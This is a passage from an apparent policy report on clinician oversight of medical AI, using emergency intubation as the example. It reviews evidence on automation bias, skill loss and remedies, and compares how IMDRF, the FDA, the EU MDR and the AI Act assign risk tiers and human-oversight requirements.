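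Liu and colleagues' analysis of 52 studies is somewhat more favourable to clinicians working with AI. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a Hindustan Times article by the hospital physician Rajiva Gupta, reports that clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone in the analysis, but that fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinician and the AI working separately. Scoring may partly explain the difference from the six settings. A doctor who says "60% likely" when the evidence supports 95% gives the right yes-or-no answer but gets a worse score if the probability is graded.

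The 2026 *Nature* study of MIRA, an AI agent that works through simulated electronic health records, is often quoted in this debate, but it compared MIRA with physicians and did not test the two working together. Gupta reports diagnostic accuracy of 87.8% for MIRA and 78.1% for physicians across 311 cases. The comparison used ten physicians, and the records covered only eight diagnoses. The study therefore gives an *e* of 12.2% and an error rate of 21.9% for clinicians alone, but no *c* or *f*. If the task were a yes-or-no decision and a reviewer caught 60% of MIRA's errors, review would help only if the reviewer wrongly overrode fewer than about 8% of its correct answers. That might be difficult for physicians who are wrong in more than a fifth of cases on their own, unless they overrode MIRA only when they had strong evidence.

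The gap can be much wider on unusual problems. In *RareLens* (2026), a study of software for rare diseases, the software alone handled 21.3% of cases successfully from start to finish, physicians using it 10.0%, and physicians without it 0.8%. Physicians succeeded about twelve times as often with the software as without it, but less than half as often as the software alone. These figures still give little support for using the software unsupervised, because it failed in nearly four out of five cases.

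*First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a randomised study in which physicians with an AI assistant planned care for written consultations. Their performance improved modestly but stayed below that of the best models alone. The transcripts contained many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. Those who used the assistant exchanged only 1.8 messages with it on average. If they had adopted everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the assistant alone, which suggests that the physicians knew things the AI did not.

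Earlier experiments with weaker models found much the same. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half of them could consult a chatbot as well as their usual resources. The chatbot did not improve their accuracy, according to ConsultantLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*. The medical reference service epocrates gives median scores, apparently from this trial, of 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for physicians using it.

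Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. Combinations of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports from their results that combinations did 0.46 better than people alone on tasks where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. This is roughly what the error formula predicts, since someone who is better at a task is presumably also better at recognising a wrong answer to it.

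Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development dispute the pessimistic reading. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), they reanalysed the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and argued that most of the experiments gave people too little opportunity to learn when to rely on the AI. The objection is fair, because a doctor who uses the same software for a year may come to know its weaknesses, but only if they find out which of its answers were wrong. An anaesthetist usually learns within a few breaths whether the tube is in the right place, whereas a doctor who decides against intubation and sends the patient to another ward may never hear what happened.

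### When the advice is wrong

Averages hide the cases that matter most for safety, when the AI is wrong and only the clinician can still stop it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong, lowers *c* in the error formula.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors in AI recommendations mislead physicians. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The assessors who scored the answers did not know which group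 each physician was in.

The physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's recommendations were wrong, so if the sound ones did no harm, the loss on the flawed cases must have been about twice the average gap, or nearly 30 points on the main score.

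The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better unaided. The AI also made errors far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Physicians who noticed one absurd recommendation may have become suspicious of the rest, which would rarely happen with software that is wrong once in 50 cases. Physicians using real software could therefore catch a smaller share of errors than they did in the trial, although the total harm would also be smaller because there would be fewer errors.

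*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were better at resisting the wrong suggestions but were still misled.

Clinicians also make the opposite mistake. According to epocrates, aversion to algorithms appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Ten of these described misplaced trust or its consequences, including doctors who accepted wrong recommendations and doctors who dismissed alerts. In some studies, trust collapsed after clinicians saw the AI make a mistake, even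 though its overall performance was still within the expected range. One memorable error can therefore raise *f* for months even if the software hasn't changed.

All of these experiments were much slower than an emergency intubation. Qazi and colleagues allowed an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and Goh and colleagues at least ten. Their results may apply to a decision about a patient who will probably need intubation within the hour. They are much less informative about a doctor with 30 seconds between attempts. Strong and colleagues found that time pressure was one cause of over-reliance, so it would be unwise to expect better results there.

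### Results in patient care

Very few studies have measured effects on patients. Of the 140 in Strong and colleagues' review, 88 concerned diagnosis, where researchers can mark an answer right or wrong from a stored image. Only 26 concerned treatment, and four of those measured patient outcomes, such as asthma attacks or deaths from sepsis. About 86% of the 140 studies reported some benefit, but that includes faster work and more satisfied staff. Strong and colleagues warn against reading the figure as an estimate of how well clinicians and AI perform together. Among the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone.

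The best evidence from ordinary care comes from 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the clinics' record system with or without AI. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The AI software, which ran on GPT-4o, analyzed their notes as they typed, gave advice automatically, and showed a red alert when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful. The AI checked the officers' work, and they were free to ignore its advice and alerts.

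The study enrolled 9,691 patients, and experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI, but the data were also compatible with no effect. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 329 of the 353 patients, so the raw percentages partly compare one clinic with another. The likely effects ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a small benefit is quite possible but a large one is unlikely.

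The officers' notes did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), an earlier study of the same clinics, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Better decisions could still be hard to detect in outcomes, because failures were rare and patients may recover despite an error or fail to recover without one. The clinics also audited their staff regularly, so there may have been fewer mistakes to prevent than elsewhere.

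The officers' responses to the red alerts are perhaps more informative than the main result. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the alerts and rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8%. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They must therefore have ignored at least 150 pieces of sound advice, even if the 232 alerts they ignored included every one that the panel did not rate as safe. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified. Outright refusals are too few to account for that, so many officers must have followed part of the advice but left out something important.

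Physicians in *First, do NOHARM* left good recommendations out of their plans for written cases, and clinical officers in this trial did the same with real patients. However, the trial excluded anyone who needed emergency stabilisation, and a typical visit lasted 11 minutes. The participants were adults and children seen in clinics, mostly with infections, so the trial's figures are weak evidence about patients with failing lungs.

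Clinicians can also miss errors in documents written with AI. In a meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that working with language models improved documentation quality, but factual error rates remained at about 26–36%. They found no overall time saving, though only three studies measured it. A wrong allergy or weight in a well-written note could lead to the wrong drug or dose months later, when the person intubating the patient has no reason to doubt the record.

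### Skill loss

Relying on AI may also make doctors worse at catching its errors, because they get less practice making the same judgments unaided.

In the study usually cited, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) observed doctors at several centres performing colonoscopies to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Many of the doctors had got used to AI software that marks suspicious areas on the screen. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors' detection rate without the AI was 6.0 percentage points lower after they had used it regularly.

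This study observed real patients, which makes it more relevant than a written test, but it did not randomly assign doctors to use or avoid AI, so other explanations remain possible. A change in the patients, a heavier workload or a change in which patients had a colonoscopy without AI could also have lowered the detection rate. Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention because they had come to expect a marker on the screen, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to use AI for some months, test all of them without it on comparable patients, and test them again later to see if the effect lasted. Strong and colleagues found that research on clinician-AI teams seldom discussed skill loss and had not studied it systematically over time.

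Aviation has dealt with the problem for longer. Ong and colleagues cite the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco, in which the pilots relied on an automatic throttle to control their speed and did not realise they had set it up wrongly. Pilots now fly by hand on routine flights when conditions are good, and European rules require 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Ong and colleagues propose similar measures for medicine: a minimum amount of practice without AI, regular tests of clinicians' unaided performance, and unannounced periods with the software switched off.

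These proposals matter more for intubation than for reading scans because the supervising clinician may have to take over by hand. If a robot placed most tubes successfully, its supervisor would get little practice, and the robot would probably fail on the patients with the most difficult airways. Trainees could suffer more than specialists, because a hospital that gave the straightforward intubations to a machine would take away the cases they learn on. Ong and colleagues call this failure to learn "never skilling" and suggest that trainees should perhaps reach basic competence before they use AI at all.

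### Testing the remedies

Any remedy has to be judged by its effect on both the share of AI errors caught and the share of correct answers overridden. Suppose a warning about AI errors makes the clinician in the earlier example more suspicious, raising the first share from 60% to 75% and the second from 5% to 8%. The final error rate would rise from 8.5% to 9.7%, but the warning would look successful in a trial that measured only the errors caught.

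**Explanations.** Software can show why it reached an answer, for example by highlighting part of an image or listing the measurements behind a risk score. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty. These features improved understanding or accuracy in 38 studies, but in 22 some formats increased mental effort or led users to rely too much on the AI (several studies found both benefits and harms). One study deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations, and clinicians who saw explanations were better at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. This is encouraging because it tests whether clinicians can catch the AI's errors. But a wrong answer can still come with a persuasive explanation. If software outlines the opening of the gullet and labels it as the vocal cords, the neat outline might reassure an inexperienced operator.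 Explanations help most when clinicians can check them against the patient.

A clinician who makes a judgment before seeing the AI's answer cannot initially be influenced by it, and any disagreement between the two is obvious. Strong and colleagues recommend designs that encourage independent reasoning first, but there is little evidence that this improves the final decision. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examines seven clinical case studies, including endoscopy studies with 274 medical professionals and a simulated AI. All seven had clinicians decide first, so they cannot show whether another order would have been worse.

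Some results favour showing clinicians the AI's output before they decide. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues, in their 52 studies, found that clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence. *RareLens* cites earlier work in which collaboration did well when the model first gathered and organised the information and the clinician then reviewed it. These comparisons concern average accuracy, and working in sequence can mean several things, including a hand-off from AI to clinician. Deciding first may still be worthwhile where the AI's rare errors are dangerous, or to maintain clinicians' skills. It takes time, though, so it suits the decision to intubate a patient who is slowly getting worse. In a sudden emergency, the doctor will usually have made a first judgment before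 anyone opens the software.

**Training.** In 35 of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, training was reported to help clinicians use AI well, especially beginners. But the planted errors in Qazi and colleagues' trial still misled physicians, all of whom had completed the 20-hour course. The course may have reduced the damage, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Practice with the particular system and its failures is probably more useful than general teaching about how language models work. Ong and colleagues recommend simulations in which the AI goes wrong and the clinician has to notice, override it and then discuss the decision. An intubation team could rehearse a wrong drug dose or a false "tube confirmed" message on a mannequin, as it already rehearses a failed airway.

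**Showing uncertainty** is in principle the most promising remedy, because it tells clinicians where to look. Suppose the AI from the earlier example flags 20% of its answers as uncertain, and is wrong in 40% of those and 2.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is still 10%. If a clinician reviews only the flagged answers, catching 60% of the errors among them and overriding 5% of the correct ones, the final error rate falls to 5.8%. Reviewing every answer at the same rates gives 8.5%, because the unflagged answers are nearly always right and reviewing them adds more errors than it removes.

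The advantage depends on accurate flags. In this example, the software is confidently wrong in 2% of all cases, and nobody would review those. Language models are a particular worry because, as Ong and colleagues note, they can sound confident when they are wrong and have no equivalent of the crosswind limit beyond which pilots may not use automatic landing. The mixed results in Strong and colleagues' review suggest that users sometimes read more certainty into a display than it warrants.

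## How regulators assign risk tiers to medical AI

A clinician who reviews an AI's output will miss some of its errors, and nobody can know in advance how many the staff of a particular ward will miss. Regulators therefore focus on the product and assign it a risk tier based on the harm it could cause. The tier determines what evidence the manufacturer must produce and who checks it. The same intubation product can be placed in different tiers under different regulatory schemes, because the schemes treat urgency, hardware and human review differently.

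### Probability and severity of harm

The usual starting point is ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

Suppose software proposes the sedative dose before intubation, and for one patient in 10,000 it proposes double the right dose. If the doctor overlooks 40% of these mistakes and one in ten patients who receive a double dose has a cardiac arrest, the risk is 0.0001 × 0.4 × 0.1, or four cardiac arrests per million patients.

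The software's failure rate is the hardest of these numbers to find. IMDRF notes in N81, its 2025 document on medical device software, that there is no broad consensus on how to estimate this probability, and suggests setting it to 1 and estimating the rest. For the sedative software, this means assuming that it has proposed a double dose, which leaves the patient with a 4% chance of cardiac arrest. A manufacturer who uses this method can't dismiss a fatal software error as rare.

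N81 also recommends choosing the category before adding any risk controls (safeguards that reduce risk). If the doctor's check is a risk control, the 40% drops out of the calculation and the chance of cardiac arrest rises to 10%. But N81 also lists the degree of autonomy among the features that affect risk, and advises manufacturers to consider whether a health professional is in the loop. One way to reconcile the two is to treat an approval step in the product's stated purpose as a feature of the product, and any check a hospital adds later as a risk control. That reading gives manufacturers a reason to write "a clinician must approve" on the label, even if clinicians on a busy ward approve nearly everything.

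Software can also cause harm indirectly, such as when a biased output makes a clinician's decisions worse. N81 includes this kind of harm and counts late, missing or wrong information as a hazard.

### The IMDRF matrix

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (N12, 2014) sorts software into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest). The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what role the software's output plays in the decision.

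A condition is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration. It is serious if accuracy matters for avoiding unnecessary procedures, such as a biopsy, or if timely treatment matters for limiting irreversible effects, but the user normally has enough time to notice a wrong recommendation. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and predictably and need only minor treatment.

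On the other axis, software "treats or diagnoses" if its output leads to immediate or near-term action. It "drives clinical management" if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by predicting a patient's risk or detecting early signs of disease. It "informs clinical management" if it gathers information or sets out options without leading to immediate or near-term action.

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
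|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A patient who may need emergency intubation is in a critical condition, so software for that decision can't fall below category II. Software for several conditions falls in the highest category that applies to any of them. IMDRF treats a serious condition as critical if lay people use the software without a specialist's support.

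The examples in N12 show that a device's category depends heavily on how its output is used. Software that judges whether a skin lesion is malignant belongs in category IV, but software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement what the clinician already knows, belongs in category III. Software that sends a ventilated patient's carbon dioxide level to a central record is in category I, because the reading is meant for later consideration rather than immediate action.

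N12 has no separate factor for human control. It partly accounts for it under the patient's condition, where it notes that urgency can affect the user's ability to reflect on an output. Transparency doesn't affect the category, so a checklist that any doctor can follow and a model that nobody can explain are in the same category if they play the same role for the same patients.

The scheme also excludes software that drives or controls a hardware device, such as the software inside a ventilator or an intubating robot, where a mistake would reach the patient fastest. The boundary is slightly unclear because the definition of "treat" includes giving therapy by connecting to other devices. N12 probably covers a separate program that passes its results to a machine, but not a program whose purpose is to run the machine. IMDRF also states that the matrix is not a regulatory classification, so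 national regulators can depart from it.

### What N81 adds

N81 covers both standalone software and software inside hardware. It gives manufacturers a long list of questions about how their software could cause harm. Several apply directly to intubation, such as whether the user has enough time to review the basis of an output, whether frequent alarms could desensitise staff, and whether the software creates a single point of failure. N81 offers no new matrix, and IMDRF declines to prescribe a single correct category for any product.

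IMDRF suggests that pain-relief software could pose a higher risk to patients who cannot take painkillers than to those who use it alongside painkillers, because the first group has no alternative if the software fails. By the same reasoning, software that confirms a breathing tube's position is riskier when it replaces the capnograph than when both are used together.

Another example is software that searches health records for signs of prediabetes and shows clinicians the patients who score above a threshold. Most of its features suggest a fairly low risk, since prediabetes develops slowly and doctors have time to check. However, clinicians get no information about patients who score below the threshold, just as they get none when an alarm stays silent on a busy ward. This gap matters more in a model that predicts respiratory failure, because a patient it misses could deteriorate within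 hours.

### Device classes in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides medical devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as ordinary rigid laryngoscopes, need only meet general controls, which require the manufacturer to register the product, follow rules on manufacturing and labelling, and report serious problems. The FDA reviews few of them before they go on sale.

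Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance tests or specific warnings. Manufacturers usually have to show that a Class II device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. They can do this without a clinical trial if laboratory tests are convincing enough.

FDA puts a device in Class III if general and special controls aren't enough to assure it that the device is safe and effective, and the device supports life, plays an important part in preventing serious illness or could pose an unreasonable risk. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must prove that the particular device is safe and effective, usually with clinical data.

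FDA can place a device that keeps patients alive in class II if it considers special controls sufficient, as it does for intensive care ventilators. A device with no equivalent on the market is in class III by default, but the manufacturer can ask FDA to place it in a lower class if the risk is low or moderate.

### Decision-support software that US law exempts

Some software escapes all three classes because US law does not count it as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption, which Congress created in the 21st Century Cures Act. The software must meet four criteria:

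- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment that monitors the patient.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

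Software that fails any of these four tests remains a device, and software that passes them all still loses the exemption if it meets the legal criteria for class III. The guidance is not binding, but it shows manufacturers where FDA intends to focus its oversight.

The ban on analysing patterns covers more than live monitoring. FDA treats a single blood pressure result as medical information, but repeated measurements can form a pattern, even when the software reads them from a patient's record. For example, FDA classifies software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate measurements to warn of deterioration as a device. FDA accepts that a continuum runs from one reading to a continuous stream, so some products will be hard to classify.

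**Urgent decisions.** FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the requirement for independent review, because the health professional is unlikely to have enough time. Urgent software is therefore a device, no matter how well its output is explained. The rule on independent review and many of the examples in the current guidance still exclude urgent software, although FDA deleted one reference to time-critical decisions when it replaced the 6 January 2026 version on 29 January. The deleted reference was in pages that mostly explain what counts as a recommendation.

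The agency uses pairs of similar products to show where it draws the line. It intends to enforce device requirements on software that estimates the risk of cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours, but not on software that estimates the risk of future events from a few facts in the chart. Likewise, it would enforce them on software that chooses a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury, but not for chronic low back pain. An estimate of whether someone with a slowly progressive muscle disease will need a ventilator next year might therefore go unregulated, while an estimate for the next hour would be regulated.

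**Single recommendations.** FDA interprets the third criterion as covering software that offers options, including a prioritized list. Software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment fails the criterion because FDA regards this as directing the professional's judgment. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements, although the software legally remains a device. An example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This exception would not apply to software that displayed "intubate now", because that decision leaves too little time for independent review.

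Giving doctors a list of options doesn't guarantee independent judgment either. If software listed "intubate" above "continue with the oxygen mask", a tired doctor might well treat the first option as an instruction.

**Automation bias** is FDA's main reason for treating urgency so strictly. The agency distinguishes between errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because nothing prompted them. It expects both to become more common in urgent situations, when there is too little time to consider other information. It cites a 2004 conference paper for this, but the reviews of clinician-AI teams also found that time pressure led to over-reliance. The agency concludes that a clinician's review is too weak a safeguard to leave the software unregulated, not that urgent advice is undesirable.

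Transparency also affects whether FDA treats software as a device. FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the software's inputs, methods, underlying data and validation results in plain language, and that the software point out missing or unexpected data. In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device, even though the decision isn't urgent, because clinicians cannot tell which information it considered or what influenced its recommendations most. With fuller disclosure the same software might be exempt, but its category under N12 would not change.

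The two documents also differ on urgency. Both describe, in almost the same words, software that helps a diabetic patient calculate an insulin dose from a meal, a blood glucose reading and planned exercise. IMDRF puts it in category II because treatment is not normally time-critical, while FDA calls it a device partly because it supports time-critical decisions. Experts may also disagree about the urgency of software for a patient who will probably need intubation later the same day.

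### The EU's Medical Device Regulation

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR) sorts medical devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves. Devices in the higher classes must be checked by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this purpose. The checks become more demanding as the class rises.

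Rule 11 is the main rule for software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose variations could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I. IMDRF uses nearly the same wording in some of the questions it suggests in N81, so manufacturers outside Europe may face much the same analysis.

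A literal reading of Rule 11 would put almost any software for emergency intubation in class III, even a simple list of textbook criteria, because a wrong decision about whether to intubate can kill. EU guidance softens the rule by considering how strongly the output influences the decision, much as N12 does. A list that only informs the doctor could then be in class IIa, but the manufacturer would have to justify that class to a notified body.

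Under the MDR, software that drives a hardware device or influences its use falls into the same class as the device. The MDR therefore covers the products that N12 leaves out, but their class depends on rules written mainly for hardware.

Rule 22 puts active therapeutic devices (powered devices that treat patients) in class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they manage the patient. Its two examples are automated external defibrillators, which detect whether a heart needs a shock, and closed-loop systems, which measure the patient and adjust treatment automatically. This is one of the few places where automation itself raises the tier. A ventilator that displays the patient's oxygen level and relies on a nurse to change the settings can be in a lower class than one that changes them automatically.

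### When a medical device is high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second layer. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, including the MDR, or a safety component of such a product, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. AI software that is itself a medical device in class IIa or above therefore counts as high-risk, while most class I software does not. The tier under the AI Act thus depends on the MDR's requirements. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, containing high-risk AI does not automatically oblige a product to go through a notified body.

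The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It keeps the MDR in Section A of the Act's Annex I, so manufacturers of AI medical devices must comply with both laws. MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, calls this "parallel requirements" in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly.

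The duties for high-risk AI in medical devices now begin on 2 August 2028. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties unless the design changes significantly. A ventilator first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years under the older rules.

The Omnibus also aims to reduce duplication by letting the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where laws such as the MDR already protect people equally well. The Commission must publish guidelines on combining the two systems by 1 August 2027. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would go further, adding AI-specific requirements to the medical device rules and making those rules the main regime for AI devices.

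Another amendment narrows the meaning of "safety component". An AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Functions that solely assist the user, improve performance or provide automation do not count. The change could matter for an AI feature built into a larger machine, but it does not help a manufacturer whose software is itself the medical device, because such software is high-risk without being a component.

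### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, to carry out.

The people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system. They must be able to intervene, or to stop the system in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

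A manufacturer that took "safe state" seriously for an intubating robot would have to specify both a stop button and a clinician with a mask within reach.

Article 14 requires people to confirm individual outputs only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The legislators could have extended this requirement to medical devices but did not. What this report calls a human-on-the-loop arrangement can satisfy Article 14. Full autonomy would be much harder to reconcile with it, at least for a dangerous physical act.

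The Act separately requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Omnibus weakened a related duty, so organisations must now take measures to help their staff learn enough about AI, rather than ensure that they do. An anaesthetist who supervises a high-risk robot would still need proper training under the oversight rule.

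### Five intubation products compared

The table applies these schemes to five hypothetical products, all assumed to be for emergency or critically ill patients. The entries are interpretations, since regulators decide based on the manufacturer's stated purpose and the product's details.

| Product | N12 | United States | EU class (MDR) | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that lists intubation criteria from the chart | II | A device if the decision is urgent | IIa or higher | Yes, if it counts as AI |
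| Model that predicts respiratory failure from monitor signals | III | A device | IIb or III | Yes |
| Camera overlay that marks the vocal cords | III if separate; not covered if it drives the device | A device | IIa or higher if separate | Yes if separate; arguable if built in |
| Robot that places the tube | Not covered | A device; class III by default if it has no equivalent | Depends mainly on the hardware rules | Probably |
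| Ventilator that adjusts itself | Not covered | A device; ordinary ventilators are class II | III under Rule 22 | Probably, if the controller counts as AI |

The chart software's classification depends most on its stated purpose. Suppose the software compares the patient's latest blood gas result and level of consciousness with published criteria, and lists those that the patient meets. It uses no images or continuous signals, shows its sources, and leaves the conclusion to the doctor. FDA accepts that standard sets of orders for admission to critical care can be exempt from device regulation, provided that clinicians can independently review the basis for them. This list could be exempt too if doctors used it to discuss future treatment with a patient whose lungs were slowly getting worse. In an emergency department, the urgency would make the same software a device. The software might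 also fall outside the AI Act, because software that only follows rules written by people generally isn't AI under the Act.

The prediction model is easier to classify. Under N12, it drives the management of a critical condition, so it is in category III. In the United States, it fails more than one of the criteria for exemption because it analyses signals from a monitor and supports an urgent decision. Adding a clear explanation to each alert would improve the product but would not make it exempt. In the EU, a model that sorted patients on arrival could also count as an emergency triage system. The AI Act lists these systems separately as high-risk, with duties that apply from 2 December 2027. A manufacturer covered by both parts of the Act follows the assessment procedure in the MDR.

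One of IMDRF's examples is software that reconstructs the airways from a scan to help doctors place catheters in the lungs. IMDRF puts it in category II because the procedure isn't normally urgent. An overlay for emergency intubation plays a similar role in a critical condition, so it falls in category III. FDA considers both to be devices because they analyse images, and identifying even a normal structure is enough to make software a device.

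If a manufacturer sold the overlay as separate software, Rule 11 would apply, and the overlay would be high-risk in its own right under the AI Act. If the overlay were built into a video laryngoscope and influenced how the operator used the blade, it might instead take the laryngoscope's class. The Act as adopted in 2024 also counted components as safety components if their failure endangers people's health. An overlay could endanger a patient by labelling the gullet as the windpipe, which weakens the argument a manufacturer could make that the overlay merely assists the user and is therefore not a safety component.

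N12 has no category for the robot, but N81's questions about it are still useful. If the camera's software misidentifies the opening and the robot acts on that error, the software is a single point of failure unless somebody checks for exhaled carbon dioxide. In the United States, the robot's manufacturer might find an existing device similar enough for class II, or ask FDA to create a new category. Under the MDR, notified bodies would look first at what the hardware does in the body. If the robot's interpretation of the image counted as a diagnostic function that largely determined the treatment, Rule 22 could move the robot up to class III, but that is uncertain.

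The schemes differ most on the ventilator. N12 does not cover it, the US starting point is class II, and the MDR puts a true closed-loop ventilator in the highest class. FDA could still ask for extra evidence on the automatic control, for which it has separate guidance. Under the AI Act, a ventilator that adjusts its pressure by a fixed formula might not count as AI, in which case Article 14 would not apply to it, even though a badly designed formula would endanger a patient about as much as a badly trained model.

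### What a tier decides

In all these schemes, more automation or a more urgent decision can move a product into a higher tier, which requires more evidence and closer inspection. A regulator can refuse a product if the evidence is too weak, but a high tier does not usually oblige the manufacturer to make the product less autonomous. In Europe, for example, Rule 22 puts closed-loop devices in class III because they act on their own measurements. The manufacturer can still sell them as closed-loop devices if it proves that they are safe enough.

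A product's tier therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much control a clinician has. The list of intubation criteria may be in one of the lower tiers, and the doctor makes every decision. The self-adjusting ventilator may be in the highest European class, and nobody approves its individual changes. But a scan-reading program for a critical disease is in category IV, the highest in the IMDRF matrix, even if a specialist reviews every result.

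The US exemption comes closest to rewarding human control. A manufacturer can avoid device regulation if its software gives the clinician options, information and enough time to judge them. But a manufacturer willing to go through FDA review can still develop software that gives a single urgent instruction, or a machine that carries it out. Most rules that reserve a decision for a person come from other laws.

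A product's stated purpose has some influence at the bedside, because regulators assess a device for the users, patients and setting that the manufacturer describes. If a manufacturer tested its robot with an anaesthetist in the room and described it that way, the evidence covers only that arrangement. If a hospital then sent the anaesthetist to another theatre, the robot would stay in the same tier, but nobody would have assessed that use.

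## Choosing a level of human control from the risk

A high risk tier obliges a manufacturer to produce more evidence, but it leaves open whether a clinician should approve each of the product's outputs. Many people think the tier settles that as well. Their argument has two premises:

1. The more harm a decision could do, the more human control it needs.
2. Human control reduces harm.

They conclude that hospitals should keep a human in the loop for decisions in the highest tier, or leave those decisions to clinicians alone. An unnecessary or badly timed intubation can kill, so by this argument a doctor should at least approve the decision to intubate.

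If safety is the reason for human control, adding control to a dangerous decision makes sense only if it makes the decision safer. The first premise therefore depends on the second, which is a factual claim and isn't always true. For example, a reviewer who overrides too many of the AI's correct answers does more harm than good.

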